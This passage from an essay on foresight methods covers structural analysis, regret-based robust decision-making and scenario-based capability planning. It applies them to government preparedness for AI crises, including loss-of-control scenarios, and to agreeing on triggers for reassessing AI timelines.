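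The school therefore follows the ranking with a study of the actors who control the key variables. Its method for this, MACTOR, starts with a table that has the same actors in its rows and columns. The diagonal cells list each actor's aims, and the other cells list what each actor could do to the others to achieve its aims. If compute ranked high in an AI study, the table might include chip makers, cloud companies and the governments that license chip exports. A team could then ask which of them would want to change the supply of compute and who could stop them.

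Arcade and colleagues also describe a case in which structural analysis was used directly to make a decision. A government commission in a Sahelian country had a food strategy with around 50 interrelated objectives. It assessed how much each objective supported the others and gave more weight to those that contributed most to the whole strategy. It then judged how far various rural development programmes would serve the weighted objectives. A decentralised programme of small weirs in the hills ranked above a more conventional plan to rehabilitate a state irrigation office. The result surprised people, but it helped the government and its financial backers agree on a compromise.

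The case is good evidence that such an analysis can help a negotiation, but Arcade and colleagues don't say whether the weirs did more for food supplies than the other plan would have. The commission also had to assess each programme separately, because weights for the objectives couldn't show what a programme would achieve.

The school defends its methods mainly as a way to organise a group's thinking. *La caja de herramientas* says that they don't guarantee good ideas, that users shouldn't feel bound by the results, and that in regional studies the process matters more than the final report. Futuribles, a French foresight organisation, warns that people who know how to use a method may come to think it suits every problem.

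None of this justifies calling a variable a lever before anyone has worked out who could change it, how, and with what effect.

### Comparing options across scenarios

A government that has identified several possible actions still has to choose between them. Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers set out in 2003, is a way to find options that do acceptably well across many scenarios, instead of the one that does best in the most likely future. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe it as an iterative process involving stakeholders. Planners revisit the decision when conditions they have agreed to monitor pass an agreed threshold. Mengesha and colleagues list American defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection among the fields that use similar approaches.

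Planners can compare options by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one in the same scenario. In the invented example below, higher scores are better.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The best scores in the three scenarios are 9, 6 and 4. Option A falls short of them by 3, 1 and 0, so its largest regret is 3. Options B and C both have a largest regret of 4, because they score 0 in the third scenario, where A scores 4. A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose A, without estimating how likely any scenario is.

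Likelihood can still change the choice. Suppose scenario 1 has probability *p* and the other two share the rest equally. The expected scores are then

A: 6*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*) = 4.5 + 1.5*p*

B: 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p*

C: 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 4*p*

Option B has the highest expected score once *p* exceeds about 0.45. At *p* = 0.7, B averages 6.9 and A averages 5.55, so a planner who chose A would give up 1.35 points on average to avoid the risk of scoring 0. That could be reasonable if 0 means a catastrophe, but a mistake if it means a wasted budget.

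The regret rule also depends on which options people think of. An option D that scores 11, 0 and 0 would have a largest regret of 6, the highest of the four, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But adding D would raise the best score in scenario 1 to 11. A's largest regret would then increase to 5 while B's and C's stayed at 4, so A would lose to both even though none of the original scores had changed.

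An influence ranking could help planners decide which variables should differ between the three scenarios. It couldn't supply the scores in the table, which require a judgement about how each option would perform.

### Preparing a government for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues applied this approach to severe AI crises in a pilot study published in August 2026. They asked what a government must be able to do across many possible crises, without first working out which is most likely. They cite influenza as a warning. It was the top risk on the UK's national register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations for it didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

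The team chose four classes of risk: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. It varied each class along three axes with two positions each, which gives eight combinations, and looked for one scenario to fit each combination. For loss of control, the axes were whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively. Four classes should give 32 scenarios, but the paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another.

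The team fixed the axes in advance, hoping to make any bias in its scenarios visible. As an American example of what can otherwise happen, the paper cites the national planning scenarios. Terrorism featured in 12 of the 15, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

The team listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. It designed a matrix in which raters assess every capability in every scenario on five criteria.

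| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much cost or harm would using it cause? | 1 to 3 |

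These questions cover much of what an influence score leaves out: what a particular action would achieve in a particular situation, what it would cost, and whether anything else could achieve the same result.

A decision rule then uses the ratings to prioritize capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each meets certain conditions. Under the "no-regret" rule, the capability must be applicable and score at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. Three other rules count only scenarios in which the capability has, respectively, the highest effectiveness, the lowest externalities or no substitute. The fifth counts only scenarios that threaten human existence and in which the capability has no substitute. The paper calls the rule about substitutes "minimax", but that rule doesn't calculate regret as the example above does.

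Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules, but not under the one that required the highest effectiveness. Mobilising institutions met that rule's conditions in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met them in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Governments would apparently need coordination in nearly every crisis, but coordination alone would rarely stop one.

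The team concluded that governments should fix coordination first. It recommended choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. These steps cost little, and they may be much harder to take once a crisis has begun.

Other capabilities take longer to build, and the raters thought a government would struggle to improvise 12 of the 13 they assessed. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with only half of them might be little better off than one with none.

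Mengesha and colleagues stress that all of these results are preliminary. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, no more than twice each, and did the rating themselves without a panel of outside experts. The agreement between decision rules is also less impressive than it looks, because the rules all use the same ratings and their conditions overlap. Any case that passes the rule for the highest effectiveness or the lowest externalities automatically passes the no-regret rule.

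The team weights all scenarios equally but acknowledges that this isn't neutral, because the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden set of weights. In the three-option example, splitting scenario 1 into two nearly identical scenarios would give B the highest average score, 5.5 against 5.25 for A, but leave the largest regrets unchanged. The study counts shares of scenarios, so this kind of splitting could affect its results. The team also picked the more severe scenario whenever several fitted the same combination, which gives severe crises more weight than an even selection would.

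An influence ranking might help a planner choose axes. The number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much within a class of risk as between classes, so the axes could matter as much to the planner as the type of threat. Mengesha and colleagues chose their axes by judgement. A structural analysis of what makes AI crises differ could suggest others, although experts would still have to rate the capabilities.

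### Deciding when to change course

The capability matrix shows what a government should be able to do, but not when it should invest. Sarma and colleagues address timing in their April 2026 review, arguing that governments should prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and difficult, especially where little preparation exists. Defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting to agree on how likely it is.

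One argument for preparing early is that being late could do more harm than being early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe. If they prepare early and it arrives in 2050, they will have hired technical staff and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, but both would still be useful. Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. Taken to an extreme, the argument for preparing early could justify almost any precaution.

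One approach is to separate investments that make sense on any timeline from policies whose value depends on the timeline. Governments would benefit from technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it arrives late. This separation helps a government choose investments, but to choose among the policies it still has to judge which timeline is more likely.

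For policies that depend on a timeline, Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observable triggers for reassessment. Their two examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long timeline.

The right evidence depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to the demonstrated capabilities of AI systems, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Governments can base help for workers on actual job losses and wage changes, although they would need years to build the programmes that deliver it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts show, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

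Sarma and colleagues don't want these triggers to be "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone has led to a dramatic change in policy. People also dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it. Mengesha and colleagues add that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can keep countries from acting together. A trigger that only requires officials to reopen a decision should be easier to agree on than one that commits them to a particular response.

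Even a trigger of this kind needs a clear measure. "More than 50% of AI research" could refer to tasks, working hours or spending, and AI could pass the threshold on one of these well before the others. AI companies are in the best position to measure it, but Sarma and colleagues expect competition and worries about regulation to make the companies reluctant to share the results. A government that adopted the trigger would therefore need to agree with the companies, well before the figure approached 50%, on what to measure and report.
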